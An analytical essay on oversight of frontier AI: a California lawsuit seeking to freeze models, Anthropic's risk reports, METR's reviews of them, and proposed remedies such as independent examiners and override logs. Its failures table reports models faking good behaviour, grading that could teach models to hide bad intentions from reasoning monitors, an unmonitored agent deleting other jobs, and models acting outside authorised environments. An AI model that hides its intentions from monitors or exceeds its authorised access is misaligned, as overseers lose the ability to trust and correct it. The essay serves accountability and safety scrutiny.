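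The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint objects to practices including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI. The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

The nonprofits want to change what happens when nobody has proved a model safe or unsafe. At present, a company can usually continue unless a regulator or court finds a reason to stop it. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the complaint's objection that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable". Other industries sometimes have the opposite burden. For example, a drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling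 it.

But the nonprofits carry the burden in court. Private plaintiffs under this law generally must have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The nonprofits also have to persuade a judge to halt work by five of the world's largest AI developers, even though a narrower order might address a particular danger.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint cites company leaders' warnings about catastrophic harm, along with documented cyberattacks by AI systems. It is reasonable to hold companies to what they say about their own products, but if plaintiffs can win by quoting a company's warnings, lawyers will advise other companies to publish fewer.

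## Do risk reports and outside review make cover harder?

Besides checking whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a company can publish a written argument about how much risk its models pose and let outsiders criticise it. Anthropic has done this in its risk reports since February 2026. METR found that an important argument in the first report did not support its conclusion. Anthropic has also used the reports to disclose failures that outsiders might never have discovered. But in most circumstances, Anthropic can continue regardless of what a report or its reviewers conclude.

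### The rules for risk reports

Anthropic piloted the format in 2025 and chose the name "risk report" to show that it was not claiming to have achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk". The reports give a rating, such as "low", and the reasoning behind it.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal model it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It also discusses whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

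Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from its previous description of them, and any safety goals it missed. If it started using a riskier model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. The company may withhold material for reasons such as obeying the law, preventing misuse, and protecting trade secrets or privacy. It must disclose each redaction, and it tries to give a brief reason.

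Anthropic must commission an external review of a risk report if its outside trustees request one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and also omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and if it finds that none has, it does not have to have that finding reviewed unless the trustees ask.

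The rules for a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost unredacted report, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. Anthropic asks them to finish within 30 days. About once a year, another outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

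### METR's review of the February report

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low". It argued that AI research is an early indicator of what models could automate in other fields, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Its main evidence was the survey of 16 staff.

METR found gaps throughout this argument. Anthropic had not explained why automation would become dangerous in AI research sooner than in, for example, weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence. METR also said that ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI progress could still speed up enormously if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

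METR had objections to the survey besides the answer option that grouped every probability below 50%. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged staff to underrate the model. Because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested measures that depend less on opinion, such as how quickly Anthropic's training methods become more efficient.

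METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the "very low" rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It agreed because its own evaluations suggested that the model lacked the ability, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. The rating was therefore probably right, even though Anthropic had not adequately justified it. Much of the evidence that reassured METR came after the model's release, too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release it.

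METR saw a good deal of private material, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for faster progress. But it saw only summaries of the conversations in which Anthropic followed up on unwelcome survey answers. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It did not, and it redacted nothing, but the possibility of a veto gives a reviewer a reason to soften its criticism.

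Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. In it, METR dropped its complaint about the count but still found the argument inadequate.

### The August report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering its models as of 15 July. These included "Model 2", an internal model that seemed more powerful than Anthropic's best public models and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

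This time Anthropic had better evidence about automated research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The results of such a test depend less on how questions are worded than a survey's do, but Anthropic still wrote the test and chose the 85% mark. The company concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

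METR had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation. A week before the risk report's cutoff date, Anthropic had made that threshold harder to cross.

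The disagreement matters because Anthropic's promises to delay, and its duty to commission a review, apply only to models past this threshold. METR's opinion has no formal effect on the determination. It also came 16 weeks after the cutoff date, and Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 in the meantime.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not whether it had left out important facts. As before, Anthropic had a veto but made no redactions.

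The failures that the August report discloses may be its most informative part. The table draws on Mowshowitz's account and on The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

| Failure | Scale | How it came to light, or what Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons filters were off for contractors who rate and test models | About 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges over 11 months | Searched the old conversations and found no clear misuse |
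| Contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work | Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks | An outsider tipped off Anthropic, which closed the gap that day |
| Grading during training took models' private reasoning into account | From 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 to 5.1% for Mythos Preview | Repeated analysis kept finding new sources of the error |
| A data error taught a model to misbehave | An early stage of training for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Restarted training from before the error |
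| Training data included transcripts of models faking good behaviour | Filters had not worked for several generations of models | Staff were investigating a recent model's behaviour |
| An employee's AI agents ran unmonitored near very sensitive resources | One incident | An agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident |

The grading error matters because Anthropic monitors models' reasoning for signs of bad intentions. A model that gets better grades when its reasoning looks good may learn to hide those intentions.

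The gap in the filters also weakens the best example of a threshold working, the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. From that model's launch until April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off, for contractors, both the filters and the logs that would have let staff notice. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the filters were meant to stop.

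In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" without considering these contractors. It has since raised that rating to "low". An outside reviewer who checked only the February argument would probably have missed the problem, because it left out the platforms the contractors used. A reviewer needs to inspect the company's systems to find such a gap.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review included criticisms that one part was too reassuring and that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair but published the section anyway. It deserves credit for printing them, but its own model is not an independent reviewer.

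Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has "employee-like access", and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the METR team has six members with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's analysis. This could fix two weaknesses of the earlier reviews, but Anthropic still decides which outsiders get access.

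### The case for reports and the case against

In an assessment for GovAI, a research institute, Williams and Freund compare three choices Anthropic had when it dropped its promise to pause. It could have kept the promise and paused, at the risk of falling behind. It could have kept the promise but used an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

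They also value the reports because they cover internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed, which no other frontier company was doing in a structured way when they wrote. The August report somewhat supports the idea that a company is more candid when a bad finding doesn't force it to stop. Anthropic might have been slower to downgrade its February rating if a worse rating had required a pause.

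The main drawback of risk reports is that they may lead to nothing. Williams and Freund expect less of a reaction when a company admits unacceptable risk but defends the release than when it breaks a promise to pause. Anthropic also sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

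Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it could have withheld. Even so, he came away somewhat less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better arguments. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely or manageable. Mowshowitz objects that having answers to those eight is little evidence that Anthropic could handle a danger it hadn't thought of.

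He also points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", which is a serious problem if the ratings are supposed to guide decisions. In the earlier example, a company should add safeguards if the chance of danger is above 2%. If "low" could mean either 0.5% or 5%, the rating doesn't show whether the company should add them.

I think risk reports make it harder for a company to hide weak reasoning, but easier to avoid blame for ignoring a result. METR could show that Anthropic's conclusion did not follow from its evidence, which would have been much harder if Anthropic had announced only that its model was below a threshold. However, nobody can accuse a company of ignoring a result if it never said how it would respond to one. Reports therefore work better alongside thresholds than as a replacement for them.

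### Remedies that keep a threshold

Companies could let an outside body with no stake in the release make the determination, which would be one sign that the threshold is a decision aid. Anthropic's policy suggests that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given an outsider that power. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reached its own conclusions, but the companies took part voluntarily.

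A company could undermine outside review by shopping for a lenient examiner. Suppose each of three examiners has an independent 30% chance of clearing a doubtful model. A company that privately consulted all three and published only the most favorable result would have about a 66% chance of getting a clearance. To prevent this, someone other than the company should appoint the examiner before testing begins and publish the finding either way.

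A company could make dated predictions by writing down, before a test, which score would lead it to delay a release or add a safeguard. This would help show that it set its threshold before it saw the result, and that a different result would have changed its decision. Anthropic's 85% threshold on CoBench is a partial example because readers can compare later models with it, but the company's policy still leaves such details open. A company could also run the test privately first and then choose a score it knows its model won't reach, so it should give its predictions to an outsider before the model is ready to test.

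If the required responses increased gradually, as capital requirements now do for American banks, a company would have less reason to loosen a threshold when a model came near it. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards "may be sensible". It did something similar when it first used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. It could also attach a step to each higher rating, which the policy does not do now. A rise from "very low" to "low" might require an outside review, for instance, and a rise to "medium" might require the board's approval. But the ratings are so vague that a company could easily stay just below the one that triggers the next step.

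Publishing near misses, such as the gap in the contractors' filters, shows that a company is willing to share unwelcome results. Anthropic does this in its risk reports and is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. The Next Web found nothing comparable from Anthropic's rivals about their safeguards.

A company can still report its harmless failures and leave out the worst. US Representative Casar, who had questioned Anthropic about its cybersecurity incidents, complained that it did not say how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year (Casar, 2026). Counting near misses can also mislead, because a company that looks hard for failures will report more than one that doesn't look. Outside inspectors could help by searching for failures themselves.

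Finally, a company could publish a log of overrides like the ones banks keep, which would show whether its exceptions always favour release. Anthropic already has to report changes to its safeguards and to reconsider some decisions to use new models internally, but it doesn't have to count how often it overrides a threshold.

The simplest way to game a log is to rewrite the rule so that a decision no longer counts as an override. Companies should therefore record changes to their thresholds in the same log. They would also fail to log exceptions that nobody knew they were making. Anthropic's staff could not have logged the missing filters as an override, because the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records. A reliable log would have to include automatic checks of which safeguards are running.
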